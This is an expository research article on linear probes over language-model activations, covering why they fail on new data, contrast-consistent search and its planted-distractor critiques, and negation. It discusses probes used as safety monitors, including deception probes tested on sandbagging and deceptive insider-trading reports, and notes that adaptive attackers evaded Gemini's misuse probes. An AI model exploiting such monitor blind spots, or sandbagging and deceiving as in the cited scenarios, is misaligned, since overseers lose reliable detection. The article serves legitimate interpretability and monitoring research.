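# When a probe fails on new examples: telling spurious cues from fragmented concepts

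## Why a failed probe has more than one explanation

A probe is a small classifier that takes a neural network's internal activations as input and predicts whether some concept applies to what the network is processing. For example, it might predict whether a statement is true or a request is harmful. Researchers use probes to find out what information a network holds. Developers have also begun to use them as monitors, since the network computes its activations anyway and a probe adds little computation. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks, and Google has drawn on that work to deploy probes in its Gemini models.

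Probes often do very well on examples like their training data but fail on new kinds of examples. In *False Sense of Security* (2025), a probe for harmful requests scored 99.6% on data from the same source as its training set and 29.5% on HarmBench, a different collection of harmful requests. The obvious explanation, which is sometimes right, is that the probe learned a surface feature of its training examples instead of harmfulness. The network might also represent harmfulness differently in the new requests, and there are several more mundane possibilities.

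### Activations, probes and directions

A language model breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a vector of numbers, called an activation, for every token. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) defines probing formally, with f_l(x) as the activation that a model f produces at layer l on input x, and a probing classifier g that maps f_l(x) to a predicted property. The researcher trains g on inputs with known labels, without changing f. The resulting score depends on the labelled dataset and the probe as well as the model. A high score shows only that a classifier can decode the property from the activations, not that the model uses it.

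Most probes in this literature are linear probes, which Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio introduced in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016). A linear probe is a vector of weights w. To score an activation x, it multiplies each coordinate of x by its weight and adds the results, which gives the dot product w · x. The probe predicts the concept when the score exceeds a threshold.

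True and false statements will serve as a running example. In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) generated simple statements from templates such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and "x is larger than y", and recorded the activations of LLaMA-2 models at the end of each statement. Two of the methods they used to choose w are common throughout the field. The difference of means is the average activation of the true statements minus that of the false ones, w = μ⁺ − μ⁻. Logistic regression fits w and b so that σ(w · x + b) matches the labels as closely as possible, where σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1.

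Logistic regression and the difference of means can give different directions even when the data contain nothing misleading. Suppose the directions for truth and an unrelated feature of the statements are not at right angles in activation space. Logistic regression tilts its weights to cancel the interference from the unrelated feature, while the difference of means stays on the truth direction. So an accurate probe's weights need not match the concept direction, which is the direction activations move when only the concept changes. Marks and Tegmark tested for this by steering, which meant adding each probe's direction to the activations of false statements. They measured how far the model's own true-or-false output shifted, on a scale where 1 means that the output is the same as for a true statement. They took directions from the city statements and applied them to statements about Spanish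 words in LLaMA-2-13B. The difference of means scored 0.77 and logistic regression 0.13, although the two kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well.

The kind of example on which a researcher trains a probe is the source domain, and the new kind on which the researcher tests it is the target domain. If target examples differ systematically from source examples, the test is out-of-distribution (OOD). The usual score is the AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve", which Gao (2026), in *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, writes as

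AUROC = Pr(S⁺ > S⁻) + ½ Pr(S⁺ = S⁻),

where S⁺ is the probe's score on a random positive example and S⁻ its score on a random negative one. A value of 1 is perfect ranking, 0.5 is guessing, and a value below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank examples backwards. No threshold appears in the formula, so a probe can rank well and still make bad decisions. One of Gao's probes watched an AI agent for signs that it was about to carry out malicious instructions hidden in a tool's output. It had an AUROC of 0.92, and at a threshold set for 5% false alarms it caught none of the 38 positive cases.

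### What can go wrong between source and target

A probe learns whatever separates the two classes in its training data. *Probing the Probes* (2025) calls a feature spuriously correlated with a concept if it predicts the concept without being causally necessary for it. Such features are the most familiar explanation for a probe that fails to transfer. In the city statements, plausibility could be one, because the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to a statement correlates with its truth at r = 0.85. Marks and Tegmark trained a probe on plausibility alone, using text with no factual content that ended in either the most likely or the 100th most likely token. The probe was accurate on statements about Spanish words, where probability and truth correlate at r = 0.95, but did worse than chance on datasets where false statements tend to be more likely than true ones.

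Wording can be a cue too. In *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), classifiers given only the words of true and false statements, not activations, scored well below chance on some target sets because the source data's associations between wording and truth were reversed there. In *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026) found a starker case among probes and other detectors that judge whether a text breaks a stated rule. Deleting the rule or replacing it with a different one did not change the detectors' accuracy.

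With fragmentation, the model represents the concept along one direction in the source and another in the target, and no single direction works for both. Even a probe that found the source direction exactly would fail on the target. Marks and Tegmark's data may contain an example. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separate along one direction, and those of the form "x is smaller than y" separate along the opposite one. (In the larger LLaMA-2-70B, the two sets share a direction.) The smaller model could have two notions of truth, but Marks and Tegmark point out that a single prominent feature would produce the same pattern if it correlated with truth in one set and with falsehood in the other. That feature would be a spurious cue. *Truth is Universal* (2024) reports that classifiers trained only on affirmative statements fail on negated ones, and either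 explanation could account for those failures too.

A very low score isn't evidence of fragmentation either. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), a probe trained on one kind of lying ranked examples from its own domain almost perfectly but had an AUROC of about 0.28 on ordinary true and false statements. A direction that works in both domains may still exist, but nothing in the source data would have favored it during training.

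The model may also hold little or no information about the concept in the new examples. A model whose training data never mentioned a town cannot encode whether a statement about the town's location is true, so Marks and Tegmark kept to statements that their models very likely understood. Belinkov notes that researchers often take low probing performance as a sign that the property is absent from the activations. That inference is even weaker when the probe comes from another domain, because the probe was not fitted to the activations it is being tested on.

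A probe can also fail because its threshold doesn't suit the new examples. If all the scores are higher in the target domain than in the source, a fixed threshold will label nearly everything positive, even though positives still score higher than negatives. *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions* (Lavi, Milo and Geva, 2025) tests a direction that marks questions a given passage cannot answer. In plots of the scores, the direction separated answerable from unanswerable questions on every dataset, but the best threshold varied from one dataset to the next.

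*Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) measures this problem in probes that predict whether a video has so far shown enough evidence to answer a question. In the seven of twelve transfer tests where positives were rare in the target, accuracy with the old threshold was on average 23 percentage points lower than with the best threshold. Refitting only the threshold, on eight labelled videos, closed 92.7% of that gap. This result makes the 29.5% on HarmBench look less conclusive. HarmBench consists of harmful requests, so the figure is the share that the probe caught at one threshold and doesn't show how the probe would have ranked those requests against harmless ones.

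*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes a less familiar possibility. For example, a probe might have to decide whether the first of three features exceeds ½, where each feature has a fixed direction (A₁, A₂, A₃) in a two-dimensional space and at most two are active at a time. The points where the first feature equals ½ form a line parallel to A₂ when the second feature is also active, and parallel to A₃ when the third is. A boundary that is right for one combination is therefore wrong for the other, even though every feature keeps its direction and none is a proxy for another.

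Finally, the labels in the target may mark a different concept. Marks and Tegmark use "truth" to mean only the factual truth of a statement, as distinct from honesty or compliance with instructions. For example, a model told to answer wrongly complies when it writes that Paris is in Egypt. A truth probe's failure to predict compliance therefore doesn't show that it fails to detect truth. Some labels are also wrong, as they were in 26% of the failures that Lavi and colleagues examined.

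### Three toy worlds

We cannot tell from the failure alone whether the cause is a spurious cue or a fragmented concept, as a simple calculation shows. Let c be the concept, which is +1 or −1 equally often, and let s be a cue that is also +1 or −1. Activations have two coordinates, and the probe is a difference of means with its threshold at zero.

In world A the activation is always (c, 2s). In the source domain the cue s equals the concept c, so positive examples are at (1, 2) and negative ones at (−1, −2). The difference of means points along (1, 2), so the probe's score is c + 4s. In the source domain this equals 5c, and the probe is always right. In the target domain s is independent of c. Because 4s outweighs c, the score has the same sign as s, and the probe is right half the time.

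World B has no cue. The activation is (c, 0) in the source and (0, c) in the target. The source probe is (1, 0), so it scores every target example 0, and its accuracy is again at chance.

Suppose we now retrain the probe on labelled target examples. In world A, the cue is +1 as often among positives as among negatives, so it averages out and the difference of means becomes (1, 0). The score of this new probe is exactly c. In world B, the new probe is (0, 1) and its score is also exactly c, so retraining succeeds completely in both worlds.

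World C has the same source as world B, but the target activation is (0, s) with s independent of c. The target therefore contains no information about the concept, so retraining the probe fails too.

| | World A | World B | World C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source activations | (c, 2s), s = c | (c, 0) | (c, 0) |
| Target activations | (c, 2s), s independent of c | (0, c) | (0, s), s independent of c |
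| Source probe | (1, 2) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Its accuracy in the target | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Its AUROC in the target | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Accuracy after retraining on the target | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Successful retraining counts against world C, provided that the target has no cue of its own that the new probe could use. Worlds A and B both remain possible. World B is an imperfect example of fragmentation, because the direction (1, 1) reads c in both domains and a probe trained on both together could find it.

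The target AUROC is 0.75 in world A and 0.5 in world B, but with real activations the two worlds can give similar values. In world A, the source probe keeps a little of the concept. Its four possible target scores are 5 and −3 for positives and 3 and −5 for negatives, so three of the four pairings come out in the right order. (The best possible threshold would raise its accuracy to 75%.) If we add random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to the second coordinate, the source probe is still more than 99% accurate on source examples, but its target AUROC drops to about 0.63. In a noisy version of world B, a slight overlap between the two directions would push the AUROC above 0.5.

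Real probes show the same combination of failed transfer and successful retraining. Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answers are correct. For short answers from Llama-3.1-8B, one of the more robust designs scored 0.63 when trained on similar data and 0.32 when trained on a single dataset from a different task, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Linear probes trained on each distribution separately still did well. Stacey and colleagues conclude that the information does not disappear and that the relationship between activations and correctness appears to change. The first conclusion is evidence against world C. The second is true of both A, where the cue's relation to the concept changes, and B, where the encoding changes.

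In *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection*, Yoo and Skapars (2026) trained a deception probe on role-playing scenarios and tested it on sandbagging, where a model deliberately underperforms, and on an insider-trading scenario in which the model reports to its manager. The probe's AUROC was 0.606 on sandbagging and 0.706 on insider trading, against 0.869 and 0.936 for probes trained on the targets. Yoo and Skapars then used target labels to choose about 15 of the main directions of variation in the source activations, and trained on source data within those directions alone. This raised the scores to 0.832 and 0.929. The same procedure would work in world A, where dropping the second coordinate leaves (1, 0), but not in world B, where the second coordinate never varies in the source. Most of the failure on these targets therefore looks more like a cue than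 like separate encodings, though the evidence comes from one model and one source dataset.

### What turns on the answer

If a probe fails because it learned a spurious cue, better training data will fix it. In world A, source examples in which s no longer tracks c would produce the probe (1, 0), which would work in any other domain with the same encoding, including unanticipated ones. Fragmentation is harder to fix. In world B, labelled examples from the target domain repair the probe for that domain but don't ensure that it works in a third, where the model may use yet another direction. A monitor built this way covers the kinds of cases its developers supplied and may miss others.

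Kramár and colleagues ran into this problem in practice when their Gemini probes, trained on short prompts, failed on long ones. Training directly on long prompts raised the cost more than tenfold. New probe designs handled long prompts, but broad generalization also required training on diverse data. Even then, the probes did not significantly reduce the success rate of attackers who adapted their prompts to evade them.

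## Unsupervised knowledge discovery: a proof and planted distractors

All the probes described so far learned from labelled examples, so somebody had to know the right answers in advance. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, set out to train a probe without labels because they were worried about questions that people get wrong. A language model trained to imitate human text may repeat common misconceptions, and one trained to produce highly rated answers may make errors that the raters can't detect. Labels written by the same people would contain the same errors, and a probe trained on those labels might learn to predict what a person would say, even when the model's own information implies a different answer.

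Burns and colleagues proposed to replace the labels with a logical property of truth. A statement and its negation cannot both be true, so a probe for truth should give them probabilities that add up to 1. They expected few other features in a language model to have this property. If they had been right, the method would have offered some protection against spurious cues, since a cue would have needed the same property to satisfy the probe's training objective.

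### How contrast-consistent search works

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) starts from a set of yes-or-no questions. The researcher writes each question q twice, once with each answer. "Are cats mammals?" becomes x⁺ = "Are cats mammals? Yes" and x⁻ = "Are cats mammals? No". One text in this contrast pair is true and the other false, and the researcher doesn't need to know which. For other tasks, the two endings can be "positive" and "negative", or the numbers that label two choices. The researcher runs the model on both texts and records its activation at the last token of each, φ(x⁺) and φ(x⁻).

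These two activations also differ because one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No". To remove that difference, Burns and colleagues normalized the two halves of the dataset separately. They subtracted the average of all the "Yes" activations, μ⁺, from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No":

φ̃(x⁺) = φ(x⁺) − μ⁺ and φ̃(x⁻) = φ(x⁻) − μ⁻.

Both halves now have an average of zero, so the ending alone no longer separates them.

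The probe is linear, and p(x) = σ(θ · φ̃(x) + b) is its estimate of the probability that x is true. Training adjusts θ and b to minimize the sum of two losses, averaged over all the pairs:

consistency loss = [p(x⁺) − (1 − p(x⁻))]²

confidence loss = min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻)}².

The consistency loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the confidence loss penalizes pairs in which neither probability is close to 0. Always outputting 0.5 gives a confidence loss of 0.25. After training, the probe's answer to q is "yes" if the average p̃(q) = ½[p(x⁺) + 1 − p(x⁻)] is above 0.5.

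The losses don't determine which answers are true, because a probe that gives every false statement a probability of 1 and every true statement a probability of 0 also has zero loss. In their evaluations, Burns and colleagues scored each probe twice, once taking a high probability to mean "true" and once taking it to mean "false", and kept the higher accuracy. This uses one bit of information from the labels.

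They tested CCS on six models and ten datasets, including movie reviews, news topics, reading comprehension and common-sense reasoning. One model, T0, had been trained on nine of the ten datasets, so they left it out of the averages. Across the other five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average. The models' own answers, corrected for bias towards one answer, were right 67.2% of the time, and logistic regression trained with labels was right 83.7% of the time. CCS beat the models' own answers by nearly 13 percentage points on T5 but did about 2 points worse on RoBERTa.

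Burns and colleagues also put wrongly answered questions before the prompts to test whether this would mislead a model without misleading the probe. Most models were unaffected, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. Correctly answered questions had a similar effect on the model, so the prefix may have lowered its accuracy because it was unusual, not because the answers in it were wrong.

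### Why consistency does not single out knowledge

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the two losses cannot distinguish truth from any other yes-or-no property of the questions. Let h(q) be such a property, equal to 1 if the question has it and 0 if not. For example, h might be whether the question contains a digit. Now define a probe by

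p(x⁺) = h(q) and p(x⁻) = 1 − h(q).

Its losses follow by substitution:

consistency loss = [h − (1 − (1 − h))]² = [h − h]² = 0

confidence loss = min{h, 1 − h}² = 0,

where the second line holds because h is either 0 or 1, so one of h and 1 − h is always 0. Neither loss can be negative, so no probe can do better. The probe's answer is p̃ = ½[h + 1 − (1 − h)] = h, which means that it answers "yes" to exactly those questions that have the property.

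Four questions are enough to check this. The table compares a probe for truth with a probe for digits.

| Question | Correct answer | Truth probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Digit probe: p(x⁺), p(x⁻) | Loss of either probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Are cats mammals? | Yes | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is 22 + 59 = 237? | No | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Is Paris in Egypt? | No | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Is 7 larger than 3? | Yes | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |

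In the first row, the digit probe's consistency loss is [0 − (1 − 1)]² = 0 and its confidence loss is min{0, 1}² = 0. The digit probe gets two of the four questions right, which is chance accuracy, yet its loss is as low as the truth probe's. A probe that answers "yes" to every question also has zero loss. It only detects whether the text ends in "Yes", which is why CCS needs the normalization step.

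The losses constrain the two members of a pair only in relation to each other. Each question has two confident and consistent answers, (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both have zero loss regardless of how the probe answers the other questions. Four questions therefore have 2⁴ = 16 zero-loss patterns of answers. One pattern is right on every question, one is wrong on every question, and the other 14 are right on some questions and wrong on others.

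Since σ never outputs exactly 0 or 1, a real CCS probe never reaches zero loss. Farquhar and colleagues cover this case with a second theorem. They start with any probe and any pattern of answers g. Wherever the probe's answer differs from g, they replace both of its probabilities with one minus their value. For example, the pair (0.9, 0.2) becomes (0.1, 0.8). The consistency loss is (0.9 − 0.8)² = 0.01 before the change and (0.1 − 0.2)² = 0.01 after it.

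The confidence loss does change, from 0.04 to 0.01, but only because the original formula gives a lower loss for probabilities near 0 and not for those near 1. Farquhar and colleagues considered this bias unmotivated and replaced the formula with min{p(x⁺), p(x⁻), 1 − p(x⁺), 1 − p(x⁻)}², which gives 0.01 in both cases. With this correction, for every probe and every pattern of answers, another probe produces that pattern with exactly the same loss.

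The theorems don't show that CCS will learn the wrong property in practice. A linear classifier may be unable to express the probes constructed in the proofs, or training may never reach them. For example, the digit probe has to give opposite scores to x⁺ and x⁻, although both contain the same digits. A linear probe can do this only if the activations have a direction for the combination of the digit and the ending, as models do for some pairs of features. The low-loss probe that CCS finds depends on the prompt, the model and the training procedure. CCS could still learn truth if it were the most prominent difference within the pairs.

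### Planted words and planted opinions

Farquhar and colleagues tested this by planting other features in the prompts. They used T5-11B, its instruction-tuned version T5-FLAN-XXL, and the 70-billion-parameter Chinchilla. Alongside CCS, they ran two standard unsupervised methods on the differences between paired activations: principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction along which the data vary most, and k-means, which divides the data into two clusters. They trained each method from 50 random starting points and reported every run, whereas Burns and colleagues had kept the run with the lowest loss out of ten.

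The first experiment's task was to classify movie reviews as positive or negative. Farquhar and colleagues added the word "Banana" to the end of half of the prompts, chosen at random, and "Shed" to the other half. Both members of a contrast pair got the same word. On the original prompts, the unsupervised methods classified the reviews well using Chinchilla's activations. On the modified prompts, their accuracy was 50%, and PCA and k-means separated "Banana" from "Shed" instead. The CCS results depended on the probe's initial weights, which were the only difference between runs. In a substantial number of runs, the probe predicted the planted word with 100% accuracy.

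The methods sometimes found the correct answer despite the planted word. When the task was to choose the topic of a text, the correct choice remained the most prominent feature in Chinchilla's activations. PCA and k-means found it, and CCS sometimes did. The planted words also had less effect on T5-FLAN-XXL. These exceptions support the prominence explanation, because the methods succeeded where plots of the activations showed the correct answer along the main direction of variation.

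The first distractor, "Banana" at the end of half the entries, doesn't occur in real datasets, so the second experiment used a more natural one. The prompt introduced Alice as an expert reviewer whose answers everyone copies, then stated her opinion of the review, positive or negative at random. The unsupervised methods learned to predict Alice's opinion and predicted the review's sentiment poorly. One mention of her opinion was enough to cause this in Chinchilla and T5-11B, while T5-FLAN-XXL required about five mentions.

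In the third experiment, the prompt showed Alice choosing topics for three other texts but never stated her opinion of the text in question. In the altered version, she chose correctly except when the topic was a company, and the prompt stated that she dislikes capitalism and always answers wrongly about companies. Half of the test texts were about companies. In Chinchilla, almost half of the CCS runs predicted Alice's wrong answer on those texts but did well on the rest, so their failure was specific to companies. PCA and k-means still gave the correct answers about companies, and T5-FLAN-XXL showed no effect.

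In the last of these tests, Farquhar and colleagues planted no feature and instead varied the instructions given with questions from TruthfulQA, a dataset built around common misconceptions. One prompt told the model to interpret questions literally and avoid common myths, and another attributed the same instructions to a Professor Smith. Both gave higher accuracy than the plain prompt in Chinchilla, particularly for PCA and k-means. They reason that such wording wouldn't matter if the methods were detecting truth. That inference seems hasty, because instructions to research each answer carefully could also change how well the model evaluates it. Burns and colleagues had already said that CCS requires the model to actively evaluate whether the text is true.

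Farquhar and colleagues offer these set-ups as sanity checks for later methods:

- Add a random word to each prompt, and score the method on that word as well as on the correct answer.
- State a character's opinion at random, and see whether the method predicts the opinion.
- Describe a character who is wrong about one topic, and score that topic separately.
- Change the instructions in ways that shouldn't affect the answers, and compare the accuracies.

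Scoring the planted feature is the important part because an accuracy of 50% on the reviews could mean that the method found nothing. Only the score on the planted feature shows that it found something else.

Farquhar and colleagues expect future methods to have more trouble with the characters than with the random words. A method could use logical rules beyond negation, and those might exclude "Banana". But a person with mistaken beliefs can still be consistent, and a language model must represent such beliefs to predict what people write. Collin Burns suggested in a separate essay that a model would contain few features that resemble truth, so researchers could go through them and pick out the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues think there would be many, including features for the beliefs of political groups, cultures and famous people.

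Their own experiments don't show that CCS found a representation of Alice's beliefs. As they acknowledge, the probe in the second experiment could simply have detected whether the word at the end of the prompt matched the word in Alice's opinion. The third experiment had no such word to match, so it is stronger evidence of simulated beliefs, but its result was the least robust of the three.

### What the contrast pairs contribute

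Burns and colleagues' own results gave grounds to doubt the supposed reason that CCS worked, its consistency property. When they took the top principal component of the differences between paired activations, with no consistency loss, accuracy averaged 70.1%, against 71.2% for CCS. Farquhar and colleagues, following an earlier analysis of these numbers, conclude that the contrast pairs and ordinary unsupervised learning account for much of CCS's performance. They also found that CCS and PCA agreed on individual questions more often than two independent methods with the same accuracies would.

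The agreement is less surprising after a little algebra, which Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024) set out in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. Let X and Y be the positions of the two members of a pair along some direction. Normalization makes both averages zero, so

Var(X − Y) = E[X²] + E[Y²] − 2E[XY].

The first two terms are large when the activations lie far from zero, which corresponds to confidence. The last term adds to the total when the two members of a pair lie on opposite sides of zero, which corresponds to consistency. PCA on the differences finds the direction that maximizes this variance, so it favors consistent directions without a special loss.

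Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, tested each of the two CCS losses without the other. On statements about cities, using Llama-2-7B, CCS averaged 99% accuracy with both losses, 98% with only the confidence loss, and 70% with only the consistency loss. On movie reviews the figures were 87%, 81% and 60%. They found that the confidence loss pulls the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. This loss, which favors prominent features, therefore contributed more to accuracy than the consistency loss, which expresses the logic of truth.

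A CCS probe can be accurate without being consistent. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* (Roger, 2023) measured the original CCS loss on questions outside the training set. The loss was sometimes above 0.2, which is the loss of a probe that always outputs 0.4. These probes often gave both members of a pair high probabilities, or both low ones. They were still usually correct because they tended to give the right member a higher probability than the wrong one.

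Roger also tried untrained probes with random weights, which averaged 75% accuracy on some of the easier datasets. This is partly because each probe is scored with its labels both ways round and the higher accuracy is kept, so it can't fall below 50%. CCS looks less impressive against this baseline than against 50%, and Roger recommends that later studies report results for random probes. A CCS co-author accepted the recommendation but pointed out that going from 75% to 95% removes four-fifths of the errors.

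The original experiments made another hidden use of labels when Burns and colleagues balanced every dataset so that the two answers were correct equally often. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* explains why this matters. Suppose that true statements are at 1 along the truth direction and false ones at −1, and that the correct answer is "yes" for 80% of the questions. The "Yes" activations then average 0.6 along this direction, so normalization moves the true ones to 0.4 and the false ones to −1.6. The "No" activations shift by the same amount in the other direction. In four-fifths of the pairs, the two activations are now close together, and a little noise can reverse their order. If every correct answer is "yes", all the activations move to 0 and the two in each pair no longer differ along this direction.

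In practice CCS tolerated a fair amount of imbalance. Its performance got considerably worse once the split reached about 20/80 on movie reviews and about 10/90 on RTE, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Some of the questions that matter most for safety, such as whether a proposed plan would be catastrophic, would be more lopsided than that. CCS could fail on those questions even if the model had a single, clear representation of truth and the prompts contained no distractors.

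### Two attempts at repair

Laurito and colleagues tried to remove planted features before training the probe. They first averaged the two activations in each contrast pair. This should cancel whatever is opposite in the two members, including truth, and leave what they share, such as the word "Banana". They then clustered the pairs by these averages and normalized each cluster separately. If all the pairs in a cluster contain the same planted word, the word shifts every "Yes" activation in the cluster by the same amount, and subtracting the cluster's average removes the shift.

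Cluster normalization was tested on six models, mainly Mistral-7B. The table shows probe accuracy on movie reviews in Mistral-7B when the prompts contain planted features. Logistic regression trained with labels serves as an upper bound.

| Method | Random words | Alice's stated opinion |
|---|---|---|
| CCS | 0.53 | 0.56 |
| CCS with cluster normalization | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| PCA on differences | 0.51 | 0.68 |
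| PCA with cluster normalization | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Logistic regression | 0.94 | 0.85 |

The method repairs much of the damage from random words, and for CCS it also works when the distractor is a stated opinion. But Laurito and colleagues assigned both kinds of distractor at random, so each cluster contained roughly equal numbers of positive and negative reviews. A spurious cue would be harder to remove because it correlates with the correct answer. If the two agreed 80% of the time, each cluster would be split 80/20, and normalizing it would remove some of the information about the correct answer along with the cue. Ordinary CCS already does considerably worse on movie reviews with that much imbalance.

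Cluster normalization barely changed the effect of instructions. On a dataset of common claims, CCS scored 0.66 with the plain prompt, 0.73 with the literal instructions and 0.76 with Professor Smith. With cluster normalization, the scores were 0.65, 0.74 and 0.76. Logistic regression scored 0.81 with all three prompts. Here the instructions apparently changed how easily an unsupervised method could find the information, but not how much of it a linear probe could extract.

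Laurito and colleagues were also unable to reproduce the result about Alice and companies in any of the three models they tried. Mistral-7B's own answers did follow her. Their accuracy on companies dropped from 0.96 to 0.39 when the prompt described her dislike of capitalism. PCA on the activations remained 100% accurate on the same questions, and no CCS run adopted Alice's view. Laurito and colleagues suggest that Mistral-7B is too small to represent her view as prominently as the much larger Chinchilla does. They state plainly that their method doesn't separate a model's knowledge from knowledge that it simulates. (Other researchers have fine-tuned models to give wrong answers on cue in order to study that problem directly.)

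Schouten and Bloem replaced the training of CCS with an exact calculation. For a direction w of length 1, they compare how much the differences between paired activations vary along w with how much the activations themselves vary. Subtracting the second quantity from the first gives

−2 Σ (w · x⁺)(w · x⁻),

where x⁺ and x⁻ now stand for the normalized activations and the sum is over all pairs. The result is large when the two members of a pair tend to lie far from zero on opposite sides. The directions that matter are the eigenvectors of a matrix computed from the activations, and each has an eigenvalue that gives the size of this sum. Standard software finds all of them at once, without a random starting point.

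This repairs the instability of CCS. On SNLI, another dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, CCS's accuracy ranged from 49% to 90% over 30 starting points, while the calculation gives a single answer with 82% accuracy. The eigenvalues also indicate whether the contrast pairs differ in one respect or in several. For product reviews, one eigenvalue was much larger than the rest, but the eigenvalues were more evenly spread on the datasets where CCS was unreliable.

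On COPA, a dataset of questions about which of two events is the more likely cause or effect of a third, two eigenvalues stood out. The direction with the largest eigenvalue was only 53% accurate. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with the most extreme scores and found that this direction separated unpleasant events, such as guests going hungry, from pleasant ones. The second direction was 70% accurate, slightly better than the best run of CCS. On RTE, the top direction was at chance.

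The eigenvalues don't identify the truth direction either. In COPA, that direction ranked second, and Schouten and Bloem recognized it by its accuracy, which they needed labels to measure. A single large eigenvalue shows that one difference dominates the pairs, but not that the difference is truth. Pairs ending in "Banana" and "Shed" would presumably produce a single large eigenvalue too.

### One representation of truth or several

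An experiment in Roger's post might seem to show that models have many representations of truth. He ran CCS repeatedly on UnifiedQA and GPT-J, each time requiring the new probe's direction to be at right angles to all earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over 20 rounds, with a smaller drop in UnifiedQA. For a probe trained on all datasets together, removing the first direction lowered accuracy from 92% to 91%. Roger concluded that there are many truth-like features and that it might be hard to find the one matching the model's beliefs.

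The CCS author who replied to him had a different explanation. If true and false statements form two well-separated clusters in a space with thousands of dimensions, many boundaries can separate them, and the resulting probes may all give the same answers. Roger himself gave an example in the discussion. Suppose every true statement is at (1, 1, 1) and every false one is at (−1, −1, −1). The probes (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) are orthogonal, and each separates true from false perfectly, yet the activations contain only one feature. The number of orthogonal probes is therefore a poor guide to the number of representations.

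Roger also erased a single direction, the difference of means between true and false statements, and both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50% accuracy. The CCS author took this as a sign that there is functionally only one truth direction. World B, the toy example with two separate encodings, shows that this doesn't follow when the means and the probes are pooled over several domains. Its source activations are (c, 0) and its target activations are (0, c), so the pooled difference of means points along (1, 1). Erasing that direction leaves (c/2, −c/2) in the source and (−c/2, c/2) in the target. A linear probe trained on the pooled data is then at chance, because whatever it gets right in one domain it gets wrong in the other. A probe trained on either domain alone would still classify that domain perfectly.

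Transfer between datasets is better evidence for a shared direction. Burns and colleagues trained CCS on product reviews alone and tested it on the other datasets, where it averaged 71.8%, slightly more than probes trained on each dataset separately. In world B, a probe trained on the source performs at chance on the target, so the encodings in these datasets can't be completely separate. But the datasets may share something other than truth. Every text in them ended in a right or wrong answer, so a feature such as whether the last word fits the preceding text could have transferred just as well.

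Roger's results for GPT-J are compatible with the possibility that CCS only detects likely endings. In the last layer, adding a remark such as "That's right!" after the answer made CCS much less accurate. Accuracy fell less eight layers earlier, and logistic regression was not affected. However, Burns and colleagues found that CCS could work in some models even when the prompt made the models' own predictions uninformative, which would be odd if it only detected likely endings.

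The planted distractors don't show whether there is one representation or several. They show that an unsupervised probe can follow the most prominent feature even when information about the correct answer is present. The information was present, since logistic regression did well in all of Farquhar and colleagues' experiments. But they fitted the regression separately to the plain prompts and to those with Alice's opinion. Like retraining in world B, that would have worked equally well if the sentiment of a review lay along a different direction in each set.

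## Negation and other features that interact with the concept

Inserting "not" into a statement reverses its truth value, but a model needs the same facts to judge it. A probe that has found the model's representation of truth should therefore do about as well on negated statements as on affirmative ones. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) tested this on LLaMA 30b in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*. They used a type of probe proposed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, which is a small neural network rather than a linear classifier. They trained the probes on true and false statements about topics such as animals, cities and chemical elements, and tested them on a topic left out of training.

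Accuracy was between 81% and 83% on scientific facts, depending on the layer, but between 37% and 41% on negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". When Levinstein and Herrmann added the affirmative facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%. They concluded that the original probes had probably learned another feature that correlates with truth in the training data but not in general.

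One of their candidates for this feature, "true and contains no negation", can't explain the low scores. A probe for it would call every negated statement false, and about half of those statements were true, so it would be right about half the time. An accuracy of 37% requires a feature that is negatively correlated with truth in negated statements. Plausibility may be one. For example, "The city of Paris is not in France" is false but has a likely ending. Marks and Tegmark found that the log probability LLaMA-2-70B assigns to negated statements correlates with their truth at r = −0.63 for statements about cities and −0.89 for statements about Spanish words.

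### A general direction and one that flips

Marks and Tegmark also found that probes generalized better when the training data contained both the city statements and their negations. This left open whether the model has one truth direction, which the mixed data help a probe to find, or separate directions for affirmative and negated statements. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler took up the question in *Truth is Universal*. They collected affirmative statements on six topics, wrote a negated version of each, and recorded the activations of LLaMA3-8B at layer 12. They approximated each activation a by

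a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τp t_P,

where μ is the average activation of the statement's dataset. The truth label τ is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. The polarity p is +1 for an affirmative statement and −1 for a negated one. Least squares then gives the two vectors t_G and t_P that fit the activations best.

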